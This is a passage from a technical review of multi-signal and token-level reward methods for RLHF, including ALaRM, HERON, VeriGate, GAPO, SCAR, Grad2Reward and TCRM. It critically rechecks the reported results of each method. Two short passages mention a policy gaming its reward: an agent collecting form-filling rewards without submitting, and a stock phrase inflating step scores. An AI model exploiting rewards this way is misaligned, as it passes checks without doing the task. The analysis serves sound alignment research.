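In question answering, ALaRM clearly beat the overall reward alone. Its lead over the weighted sum was smaller than the spread between seeds, and it did no better than factuality alone. On the project page, Lai and colleagues write that ALaRM "holds the best in both mean rewards and pairwise comparisons". That is true of its average against all three rivals, which was 54.1%, but factuality alone was close behind at 53.4%. By this judge's comparisons, a developer could have dropped the overall reward and got about the same result. UltraRM scored ALaRM higher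 than factuality alone in 57.3% of pairs, but ALaRM was trained on UltraRM's scores.

The translation win rates are too close to 50% to show much. When judged by grammatical errors, ALaRM beat the overall reward alone in 57.8% of the pairs that weren't ties. But both had the same average error rate, 1.203%, so ALaRM's losses must have been by larger margins, on average, than its wins.

These experiments also don't show whether the threshold helped. The weighted-sum policy apparently trained without the sigmoid, so ALaRM differed from it in both the threshold and the sigmoid. The released code has a separate switch for the sigmoid, so the two changes would be easy to test separately. The threshold may also have excluded few answers once the policy improved, which would make ALaRM work much like an ordinary sum. By the end of training, the average overall reward on the test set was 0.617 for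 question answering and 0.928 for translation, both above the threshold, though those answers came from greedy decoding, which probably scores higher than the sampling used in training.

### Correcting the overall reward's errors or repeating them

ALaRM is meant to make up for a noisy overall reward, but it selects aspect rewards by how well they agree with that same reward. This is reasonable if the overall reward and the aspect rewards make independent errors. Suppose the overall reward scores the worse answer higher in 25% of pairs. An aspect reward that is wrong in 10% of pairs will then disagree with it on 30% of them, and one that is wrong in 30% will disagree on 40%, so selecting the one that disagrees less also selects the more accurate one.

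When an aspect reward shares the overall reward's errors, ALaRM can choose it over a more accurate one. A perfect aspect reward would disagree with the overall reward on the 25% of pairs that the overall reward gets wrong. An aspect reward that made 20 of the same 25 mistakes in every hundred pairs, and no others, would disagree on only 5% of pairs. ALaRM would therefore choose it over the perfect one, although it could correct only a fifth of the overall reward's mistakes.

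Lai and colleagues tested their selection by training ALaRM with each aspect in turn. The table shows how often each policy beat the other three on average.

| Aspect used in ALaRM | Wins by overall reward | Wins by gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality (selected) | 51.9% ± 1.7 | 54.7% ± 0.7 |
| Length | 51.7% ± 0.2 | 44.8% ± 1.3 |
| Completeness | 49.5% ± 0.8 | 45.0% ± 1.5 |
| Relevance | 46.9% ± 0.7 | 55.4% ± 1.1 |

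The selection rule avoided the two aspects that the judge ranked lowest, but relevance did slightly better than factuality, winning 51.1% of their direct comparisons. The overall reward ranked relevance last and put length almost level with factuality, while the judge ranked length last. Lai and colleagues attribute such conflicts to biases in the overall reward and treat them as outside the paper's scope, but whether the selection rule is safe depends on those biases. The judge is also biased, so we can't tell from the table whether it or the overall reward was right about length.

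Errors in the overall reward can also affect which answers get factuality rewards. An accurate answer gets none if UltraRM underrates it at 0.5, but a fluent answer with false statements gets them if UltraRM gives it 0.9. Near the threshold, a small error in the overall reward can change the total reward a lot. At the paper's weights, two answers of four true sentences with overall rewards of 0.59 and 0.61 would get total rewards of 2.95 and 5.54.

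Above the threshold, factuality changes which of two answers scores higher only when their overall rewards are nearly equal. Replacing a true sentence with a false one lowers the score by 0.24 points, which an extra 0.05 standard deviations of overall reward would offset. ALaRM still raised the share of true sentences from 73.6% to 75.2%, as much as training on factuality alone did. It scores each sentence for factuality, which may have helped the policy learn from such small differences.

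A developer can check an aspect reward before training by having people judge a few hundred of the pairs on which it disagrees with the overall reward. If people usually agree with the aspect reward, its high disagreement rate is a reason to keep it.

### Ranking the signals instead of adding them

HERON, a method by Bukharin and colleagues, replaces the sum with a decision tree. A person ranks the signals by importance, and a program uses the ranking to label pairs of responses. The program first compares the two responses on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a margin, usually one standard deviation of that signal, it labels the better one as preferred and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next signal, and it discards pairs that don't differ enough on any signal. The labels are then used to train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, or to train the policy directly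 with DPO.

For language models, the team used the HelpSteer dataset, in which people rated responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. They ranked correctness first, then helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Suppose answer A gets 4 for correctness and 1 for everything else, while answer B gets 2 for correctness and 4 for everything else. An equal-weighted sum prefers B by 18 to 8. With a margin of 1, HERON prefers A, because higher scores on lower-ranked qualities can't make up for a large loss of correctness. The scale of a signal doesn't matter, because doubling every score also doubles the margin.

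Small losses are still for sale, and they can make the labels contradict one another. Take three answers with these scores, again with a margin of 1:

| Answer | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 |
| Y | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 4 | 0 |

X and Y are within the margin on correctness, so X wins on helpfulness. Y beats Z in the same way. But Z beats X on correctness, because its score is 2 higher, which is more than the margin. A reward model gives each answer a single number and can't represent such a cycle, so if all three pairs are equally common in the data, it will learn to give all three answers the same score. Removing the margin would prevent cycles, but then even the smallest difference in correctness, including one caused by annotator error, would decide the comparison.

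Bukharin and colleagues trained Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and used three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet to compare its answers with those it gave before preference training. With HERON, the trained model won 64.6% of comparisons on average, against 56.1% for a weighted sum with equal weights and 57.1% for one whose weights shrink with rank. But they used DPO for HERON and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, for the weighted sums. This difference could explain some or all of the gain.

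The traffic light experiment is a better comparison because the reward is simpler to check and the weighted sum also used the ranking. Policies trained with HERON did better than those trained on the weighted sum, and even outperformed those trained directly on the formula used for grading. On code generation, HERON solved 10.2% of problems within 50 attempts, a small gain over the 9.8% solved by the best earlier method, whose reward depended on test results and error types.

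HERON needs a ranking of signals that people accept. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study would have ranked safety and engagement differently, which would produce opposite labels for some pairs. Bukharin and colleagues suggest randomly swapping the order of equally important signals. They recommend HERON when several signals are easy to obtain and a person can rank them, but say they did not design it for conflicting objectives.

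### Gates that depend on success or failure

The same idea of priority applies to rewards for intermediate steps. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes an agent that can collect rewards for filling in a form without submitting it. The guide recommends a *gate*, which gives the step rewards only if the agent completes the task. It warns that this fails when success is rare, because the gate then removes the step rewards from almost every attempt and leaves the agent with almost nothing to learn from. ALaRM largely avoids this problem by setting its threshold so that about 30% of the starting policy's answers pass.

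*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) uses a more lenient gate for software agents, which withholds lower-priority rewards only when a higher-priority reward is negative. The agent gets −2 if it never submits its work, −1 if it submits an empty change, 0 if its change fails the tests and 10 if it passes. Since 0 is not negative, an agent whose change fails the tests can still earn its other rewards, such as those for using its tools in the correct format.

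*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) instead uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, only when every sampled solution is wrong. It trains on maths problems with GRPO, sampling eight solutions per problem, and a program called a verifier checks the final answers. If all eight are wrong, the policy learns nothing from the reward. This happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct before training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data. When some solutions are right and others wrong, VeriGate is ordinary GRPO.

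Each step gets credit for its own score and for those of all later steps. If step j of solution i scores $r_{i,j}$ and the solution has $S_i$ steps, then

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma_c}.$$

Here $\bar c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c$ over all steps in the eight solutions. Every token in a step gets that step's advantage, $A$. A step that looks doubtful but leads to good work can therefore still get credit.

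| Training of the 1.5B model | Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the verifier only | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, verifier only | 26.6% |
| One process score per solution, no gate | 10.0% |
| One process score per solution, with the gate | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7B model, which come to 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from one benchmark, AMC, and the results table doesn't include the spread between training runs. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step rewards, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

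Most of the improvement over the ungated versions came from the verifier gate. Adding the gate to a single process score per solution raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while replacing that score with step rewards added 1.1. The ungated versions didn't use the verifier at all, so this comparison doesn't show that a gate is better than a sum. Agrawal and colleagues tested a sum separately by adding the verifier's reward to every step score with various weights. Larger weights didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

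VeriGate's sums can also favor longer solutions and earlier steps. Suppose all eight solutions have three steps and every step scores 0.8. The cumulated rewards are 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8, which give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, even though the steps are equally good. If one solution had more steps than the others, its first steps would earn even more. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every cumulated reward for a problem leaves the advantages unchanged, which removes one way to exploit the process model. But the proof doesn't cover a stock phrase that adds 0.1 to every step score, because in a ten-step solution this adds 1.0 to the cumulated reward at the first step and only 0.1 at the last. The gate does limit the problem to questions the policy can't yet solve.

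Gating makes most sense when the controlling signal is more reliable than the signals it gates. A verifier for maths answers meets that condition far better than the learned overall reward that controls the gating in ALaRM.

### Balancing the gradients of conflicting aims

Sometimes no signal should have priority. Li and colleagues study helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict because a model that refuses to answer is perfectly harmless but unhelpful. Their method, GAPO, keeps the two rewards separate and combines their gradients. A reward's gradient points in the direction of the small parameter change that raises the reward fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase.

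An earlier algorithm, MGDA, looks for a direction that improves every reward. It weights the gradients so that their sum is as short as possible, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\| \sum_i \alpha_i g_i \Big\|^2.$$

If the shortest sum is not zero, a small step in its direction raises all the rewards. If it is zero, no such direction exists and training stops. GAPO first divides each gradient by its length (or, in a second version, by the square of its length) so that a reward with a small gradient doesn't dominate the result.

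Suppose a model has only two parameters, with a helpfulness gradient of (3, 0) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1). The rate at which a step changes a reward is the dot product of the step and that reward's gradient.

| Method | Direction of the step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted sum | (1.00, 0.50) | +3.00 | −0.50 |
| MGDA | (0.18, 0.71) | +0.53 | +0.53 |
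| GAPO | (0.15, 0.35) | +0.44 | +0.21 |

The weighted sum improves helpfulness but reduces harmlessness. MGDA improves both equally, which limits progress on a reward that still has a lot of room to improve. GAPO also improves both, but favors the reward with the larger gradient.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and scored its answers with the same two reward models they trained it on. On prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the starting model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone gave 9.52 and −11.77, MGDA gave 7.34 and 5.94, and GAPO gave 7.48 and 7.92. GPT-4o, a more independent judge, also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF, an earlier method. It rated the version that divides by the length well above the one that divides by its square, though the reward models scored the two similarly.

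The comparison with a weighted sum of rewards is less favourable, and it uses a different version of the method. This version, P-GAPO, normalizes the gradients and adds them using weights that the user sets for each aim. It did better than the weighted sum of rewards when the weights were 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse when they were 0.2 and 0.8. Because P-GAPO only takes a weighted sum of gradients, it can't guarantee that both rewards rise. In the two-parameter example, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness would lower harmlessness. The result therefore supports putting the gradients on a common scale more than it supports looking for a shared direction.

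The guarantee for GAPO itself holds only for small steps and exact gradients, but training estimates gradients from sampled answers. To save memory, the team also calculated the weights using only the model's last layer, so the chosen direction may not improve both rewards once the other layers change.

GAPO also sets no minimum for either aim, so training can stop at a balance that is still unsafe. Safe RLHF does, by maximizing helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. In Li and colleagues' tests, the starting model already came close to meeting the limit, so the algorithm soon reduced the weight on harmlessness, and the score rose only from 1.78 to 1.83. The average answer was within the limit, but nearly a third of the answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts were harmful according to the reward model. A developer who needs every answer to be safe has to set the limit on individual answers, or on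 the share that fail, instead of on the average.

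## Dividing one overall score among sentences and tokens

A developer who has only an overall reward can divide it among the parts of a response without collecting new labels, but this adds no human judgment. If the reward model doesn't detect that a sentence is false, dividing its score won't penalize that sentence for being false. At best, the policy learns faster or more reliably to produce responses the reward model already scores highly.

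The simplest method scores the answer again after each sentence and treats the change as that sentence's reward. In the running example, the scores might develop like this:

| Text so far | Score | Reward for the newest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| Sentence 1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Sentences 1 and 2 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Sentences 1 to 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| The whole answer | 0.4 | +0.3 |

The four rewards still add up to 0.4, but the false sentence now gets a penalty instead of the +0.1 that an equal split would have given it. Wu and colleagues calculated their detoxification rewards this way, which is a form of potential-based shaping.

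Their toxicity classifier could score half a text about as well as a whole one. An ordinary reward model usually can't, because it is trained only on complete responses. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this on preference pairs. Halfway through the responses, ordinary reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters favoured the better one in 48.0% to 60.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. At the end, they favoured it in 83.9% to 93.5% of pairs. With such a model, the intermediate scores in the table would be mostly noise. Adding an end marker to each unfinished text might help, but the reward model would then be scoring an answer that stops too early.

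A developer can avoid intermediate scores by dividing the final score after the fact, or can train a model whose intermediate scores mean something.

### Dividing the score after the fact

ABC, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the reward model's attention weights. These weights set how much information each position in the text takes from earlier positions. As Nikulkov describes it, ABC divides the final score among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights at the last token. This takes little computation, but Chen and colleagues object that attention may not reflect what caused the score. Attention weights are also never negative, so if the score is 0.4, ABC can give the false sentence a small reward but not a penalty.

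SCAR, a 2025 method by Cao, Zhang and colleagues, divides a response's overall score among its parts using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. A part's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. These values add up to the overall score and can be negative.

The choice of rule matters a lot when sentences repeat each other. Suppose two sentences state the same useful fact, and the reward model gives 0.3 to either sentence alone or to both together.

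| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score as the text grows | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop in score when the sentence is deleted | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All three rules use the same reward model, and we can't tell from its scores which rule is right. The top row seems best for a policy that writes from left to right, since it gives no credit for repeating the fact. Deletion gives neither sentence any credit, because the fact remains when either one is removed.

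Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Four sentences have 16 possible combinations, but 80 tokens have about $10^{24}$, so a practical method has to sample combinations or group tokens. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a PPO step took 11.7 seconds with ordinary RLHF, 13.2 with ABC and 27.0 with SCAR. The reward model also has to score texts with pieces missing, which differ from its training data.

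### Shares from the model's gradients

A gradient can replace all those extra scores with one calculation. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. One backward pass through the model shows how its output would respond to a small change in each token's embedding.

Grad2Reward, the method by Zhang and colleagues, applies this to a judge that decides whether a response meets a criterion in a rubric. Let $e_t$ be the embedding of token t and $g_t$ the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict. The token's influence $b_t$ and its reward are

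$$b_t = g_t^{\top} e_t, \qquad r_t = r \cdot \frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(b_k/\tau)}.$$

r is the reward for meeting the criterion, and τ sets how strongly the division favours influential tokens. With τ = 1, three tokens with influences of 2, 1 and 0 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. The shares are always positive, and if the judge decides that a response fails a criterion, no token gets any reward for that criterion. The false sentence can therefore get a negative reward only if the rubric has a criterion with negative points, such as one for making false claims.

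On ResearchQA, the Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way scored 68.9, 3.0 points more than with ordinary rubric rewards and 1.9 more than with RuscaRL. Across three policies and four benchmarks, the gain over ordinary rubric rewards was 0.4 to 5.4 points with the main grader. Zhang and colleagues also tried dividing the reward among tokens according to the size of each token's gradient (its L1 or L2 norm), ignoring its direction. The results below are for the smallest policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

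| Reward | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per response | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| Divided by gradient size, L1 | 38.7 | 33.1 | 55.6 | 37.8 |
| Divided by gradient size, L2 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 54.9 | 40.0 |
| Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |

Both versions that use only gradient size do worse on HealthBench and RaR-Science than training with a single reward per response, which suggests that dividing a reward badly among tokens can be worse than giving it all at the end. The paper concludes that every gradient-based version beats a single reward, but its comparison lists the untrained model's scores as the single-reward baseline. The table above uses the trained baseline from the paper's main results.

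Grad2Reward is also biased towards early tokens. For each token, it adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the response, then compares the sum with the average of these sums over all positions in all the sampled responses. If a reward of 0.4 is spread evenly over 80 tokens, the sum is 0.4 at the first token and 0.005 at the last. Early tokens therefore get a positive advantage and late tokens a negative one, even when every response is equally good. VeriGate has a similar problem with early steps.

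Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use gradients to divide the scores of a process reward model. They define a token's influence as the change in a step's score when a blank token takes its place. Calculating this exactly would take one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate it as the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. If step s has score $R_s$ and token i has influence $I_i$, the token's reward is

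$$r_i = R_s\,(1 + \eta w_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}.$$

P2T gives every token the full score of its step and gives influential tokens an extra amount. In a bad step, where $R_s$ is negative, influential tokens get a larger penalty. P2T therefore adds to the reward instead of dividing a fixed total.

The experiments separate the effect of new information from the effect of where the reward is placed better than most do. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the policy, average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks was 48.0% with a reward for the final answer only. Adding the process reward model's step scores, which provided new information, raised it to 50.6%. Redistributing those scores within each step, without any new judgments, raised it further to 53.8%.

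The last gain is larger than the formula suggests. With η = 0.5, the extra rewards in a 50-token step add up to half of $R_s$, while the basic rewards add up to 50 times $R_s$. The redistribution changes the step's total by 1%, although a single influential token could get up to 50% more. The result also depends on the choice of blank. A padding token, which normally fills unused space, gave the 53.8%, but the marker that ends a turn gave 50.3%, slightly less than the undivided step scores. The paper reports a single figure for each setting, so the gain needs to be replicated across training runs. It also comes from reasoning problems, where the step scores are probably more reliable than a reward model's score for an essay.

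### Token rewards from probability ratios

Another approach is to learn token rewards from the same preference pairs. RTO, which Zhong and colleagues published in 2025, gets them from direct preference optimisation. After DPO training, the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model works as a reward. Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, this reward comes already divided (leaving out a constant factor):

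$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If preference training lowers the probability of a wrong date from 8% to 2%, that date gets a reward of ln(0.02/0.08), or −1.39. RTO then uses PPO to train the policy on these rewards.

This method divides the score more usefully but makes the overall score less reliable. Nikulkov trained reward models with ImplicitPRM, another method that uses this ratio. Halfway through the responses, these models picked the better one in 73.6% to 79.8% of pairs, far more often than ordinary reward models did. But on complete responses they were right only 78.2% to 84.4% of the time, and they were less accurate than the ordinary model of the same size in every direct comparison.

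Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use a similar ratio without preference pairs. They fine-tune a model on 100,000 example answers and save a copy halfway through. A token's reward is its log-probability under the finished model minus its log-probability under the halfway copy. Without the subtraction, every token would get a reward of zero or less, and the policy would learn to write short answers.

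One example of the method uses a question about overtime pay at 1.2 times the normal rate. In a solution altered to multiply by 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. But the ratio measures how much more probable the second half of fine-tuning made each token, so a good answer in a style that the fine-tuning examples lack could score badly.

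Yin and colleagues (2025) learn a reward for each segment of several tokens. A preference label constrains only the combined score, so in the running example, segment rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 fit the label as well as 0.3, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.3, since both add up to 0.4. The model can distinguish between them only by using patterns across many responses. If invented dates appear more often in rejected responses, the model can lower its loss by giving them low rewards wherever they appear. It will do the same for a harmless phrase that happens to be common in rejected responses.

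### Training a reward model to predict its final score

Nikulkov's temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM) keeps the ordinary reward model but trains its output at every token to predict the final score. If half of the likely continuations of an unfinished text would score 0.8 and the other half 0.2, the output at that point should be 0.5.

TCRM adds two losses to the usual Bradley–Terry loss and applies them to both responses in each pair. With $r_k$ as the output after token k, and K as the last token, they are

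$$L_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - \mathrm{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k \ge 1} \big(r_{k-1} - \mathrm{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient, sg, holds the later output fixed during training, so that the earlier output moves towards it. The lookahead loss pulls every output towards the final score. Average squared error is smallest at the mean, so the output that minimises this loss is the expected final score. The smoothness loss pulls each output towards the next one, which passes information back through the text one token at a time.

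With the scores from the running example, measured only at the ends of sentences, the lookahead loss is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.14. The smoothness loss is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.43. The 0.25 comes from the drop at the false sentence, so the smoothness loss penalizes the signal the developer wants. Nikulkov acknowledges this trade-off and keeps the weights small, at 0.1 for smoothness and 0.01 for lookahead. In a test with smoothness alone, a weight of 10 reduced accuracy on complete responses from 92.6% to 87.3%.

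He trained the models on Skywork's dataset of 80,000 preference pairs, holding out a tenth of it for testing.

| Base model | Ordinary, halfway | TCRM, halfway | Ordinary, complete | TCRM, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

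TCRM made outputs halfway through a response much more accurate, especially in the larger models, and barely changed accuracy on complete responses. A TCRM model trained and tested on HH-RLHF, whose labels are harder to predict, was right 66.1% of the time halfway through a response and 72.5% of the time at the end.

Predicting the winner from half a response doesn't require finding any errors, though. If the responses in a pair come from different language models, the writing style may be enough to predict the winner. ProcessBench is a better test, because a model has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution. The scores below combine accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.

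| Model | Training labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Steps, marked by people | 56.5 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 43.2 |
| RLHFlow, Llama 3.1 8B (better version) | Steps | 28.4 |
| ABC, Llama 3.1 8B | Final answers | 24.7 |
| TCRM, Llama 3.1 8B | General preferences | 23.7 |

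The best models were trained on labels for individual steps, as we would expect if even clever ways of dividing an overall score can't replace new judgments. The comparison isn't clean, since the Qwen models started from a maths model. RLHFlow's score also suggests that poor step labels can be worse than none. In the last row, which matters most for RLHF, TCRM found far fewer errors after training on general preferences than after training on maths answers.

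A predicted final score also depends on how the answer is likely to continue, not just on whether the text so far is correct. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the score fell when the answer continued from "Rome" to "Rome, also known as", and partly recovered when the rest of the sentence turned out to be true. Using these changes as rewards would penalize the policy for words that contain no mistake.

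In his PPO experiments, Nikulkov avoided this problem by leaving the reward at the last token. He used TCRM as PPO's value model instead, since its intermediate outputs predict the final reward. With the settings he used, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction just before that token. If the predictions matched the scores in the running example, the first token of the false sentence would get an advantage of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

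He tried three versions, all with Llama 3.1 8B as the policy. One used TCRM only to initialize an ordinary value model. Another kept TCRM frozen and used it for both jobs. The third froze most of TCRM and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to predict values.

| | Ordinary PPO | TCRM with adapter | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 75.1 GB | 54.9 GB (−27%) | 54.8 GB (−27%) |
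| Time per training step | 66.4 s | 67.7 s (+2%) | 54.1 s (−19%) |

Gemini 3 Pro compared answers from the adapter version of TCRM with those from ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair in both orders. It preferred the adapter version in 33.7% of cases and ordinary PPO in 34.3% (p = 0.85). In the rest, it judged the answers tied or its verdict changed with the order. The margin of error on the difference is about 5 points, so a small gain or loss is still possible. The time saving came from the frozen version. Only another reward model checked that version's answers, and it scored them about as highly as those from ordinary PPO.

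TCRM therefore let PPO use fewer resources but didn't improve the answers. An ordinary value model became accurate after only 20 to 30 training steps, which may be why starting with an accurate one made so little difference to quality. The experiment doesn't test TCRM's intermediate scores as rewards.

### S2T-RLHF: sentences first, then tokens

S2T-RLHF, the method by Chen and colleagues, measures how much a sentence matters by deleting one content word from it and scoring the whole response again. It does this up to three times per sentence, with a different word each time. It then fits a vector $v_i$ that relates the changes in the sentence's embedding to the changes in the score.

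Nash bargaining, a rule for dividing a joint gain among several parties, turns these vectors into shares. The program looks for positive numbers $\beta_i$ that satisfy

$$u_i = \sum_j \beta_j\, v_i^{\top} v_j, \qquad u_i \beta_i = 1,$$

and gives sentence i the share $\omega_i = u_i / \sum_j u_j$. If a response has two sentences whose vectors have lengths of 2 and 1, the shares are two thirds and one third.

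With two sentences, the shares depend only on the lengths of the vectors $v_i$. If deleting words from a sentence raised the score by the same amounts that it now lowers it, $v_i$ would point the opposite way but have the same length, so the sentence's share would not change. A sentence that hurts the response can therefore get as large a share as one that helps it. With more sentences, the shares also depend on the vectors' directions, but every share is still positive.

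In the token stage, a small network gives each token a positive number, and dividing by the sum for the sentence gives the token's share $c_t$. The network learns along with the policy. The token's weight is $w_t = \omega_s c_t$, where $\omega_s$ is the share of the sentence it belongs to. S2T-RLHF doesn't pay these weights out as separate rewards. It uses them to adjust the advantage A of the whole response:

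$$A_t = A\left[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\right)\right].$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and clip keeps the ratio within fixed limits so that a few tokens can't dominate the update.

Suppose the four sentences in the running example get shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3, with equal shares for the tokens within each sentence and λ = 0.5. The response had an advantage of +0.1 when the average score was 0.3, and −0.1 when the average was 0.5.

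| Advantage of the response | Each token in the true sentences | Each token in the false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| −0.1 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

When the answer scores well, the update still makes the false sentence more likely, though less so than the others. When the answer scores badly, the update penalizes the true sentences more than the false one. Giving the false sentence a larger share would only reverse the problem, because the update would then reinforce it most when the answer scores well. The paper argues that ordinary RLHF is unstable partly because most tokens in a response get advantages with the same sign, but its own formula doesn't change that. Using the differences between successive scores, as in this section's first table, would give the false sentence a penalty of −0.5 whether the answer scores well or badly.

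The main experiments used PPO to train Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF, with a 2-billion-parameter reward model. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, compared the answers. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that S2T-RLHF won and lost. The rest were ties.

| S2T-RLHF compared with | GPT-4o-mini | RM-Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 53.0 to 36.5 | 51.1 to 39.5 |
| ABC | 51.5 to 38.0 | 48.7 to 43.8 |
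| SCAR | 48.1 to 43.1 | 45.8 to 44.1 |
| Sentence shares only | 54.5 to 35.4 | 49.5 to 44.6 |
| Token shares only | 48.6 to 41.6 | 52.2 to 43.5 |

S2T-RLHF clearly beat ordinary RLHF, including with two smaller policies and different reward models. Its lead over SCAR was much smaller, only 1.7 points as measured by RM-Gemma-7B. On prompts from other datasets, S2T-RLHF lost to ABC on two collections of toxic or hateful text and to SCAR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

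The two evaluators gave conflicting results about which stage matters more. GPT-4o-mini's results suggest that token shares alone work better than sentence shares alone, and RM-Gemma-7B's suggest the opposite. Chen and colleagues also compared each version directly with ordinary RLHF. Sentence shares alone won 48.5% of comparisons and lost 39.1%, token shares alone won 51.4% and lost 38.8%, and the full method won 53.3% and lost 38.3%. The bargaining therefore raised the win rate by about two percentage points compared with giving every sentence an equal share.

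All the methods made the same number of updates but used different amounts of computing time. A step of S2T-RLHF took 21.2 seconds, mostly because of the extra scoring, so ordinary RLHF could have made 1.8 times as many updates in the same time. The GRPO experiments with heavily sampled step rewards showed that a dense reward that does better with equal updates can do worse with equal computing time.

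### Does finer division amplify noise?

Chen and colleagues tested whether very fine division makes training unstable by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from the usual $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to as much as $10^{-5}$. In the first 500 updates, the version with only token shares moved away from the reference model fastest, and its rewards varied more. In one run at the highest rate, ABC and SCAR broke down, but S2T-RLHF did not. The average reward for ABC and SCAR fell below zero and stayed there for much of the training, while their distance from the reference model kept growing.

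The collapse is weaker evidence for dividing the score among sentences than it seems. It comes from a single illustrative run, and S2T-RLHF may have avoided it because it limits how far a token's advantage can depart from that of the whole response, which ABC and SCAR do not. The version with only token shares has the same limits, and the paper reports that it drifts faster, not that it collapses.

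At the normal learning rate, finer division didn't clearly make training less stable. The paper measures stability partly by how much PPO's objective changes between logged points. Early in training, the average change was 0.011 for ordinary RLHF, 0.006 for token shares alone, and 0.001 each for sentence shares alone and the full method. The reported spreads, from 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the differences between these averages, so the ranking is uncertain.

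Dividing a total score does not in itself amplify an error in it. If a total of 0.4 should have been 0.3, splitting it equally among 80 tokens makes each token's reward too high by 0.00125, which is the same proportion. Estimating unequal shares does add noise, and it is harder for a single word than for a whole sentence because a word usually affects the score less. Random errors in these estimates average out over many updates, but a consistent bias does not. For example, if the reward model overvalues a polite opening, token shares could concentrate the credit on those few words in every response.

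The Grad2Reward and P2T results also suggest that tokens are not always too small a unit for assigning reward. Both methods divided a reward among tokens and got better policies, although their rewards came from rubrics and maths steps instead of a preference model. P2T and S2T-RLHF keep most of the coarser signal and use the token shares to adjust it only slightly. This is a sensible precaution, especially at high learning rates, but Grad2Reward did well without it.

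Before training a policy on a divided score, a developer can check whether the division gives false sentences the lowest rewards. QA-Feedback contains answers in which people marked the false sentences. If an answer has four sentences and one is false, a random division will give that sentence the lowest reward a quarter of the time. A method that does no better isn't finding the errors, and its dense rewards are unlikely to teach the policy which sentences to change.

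## Feeding finer rewards to the policy optimiser

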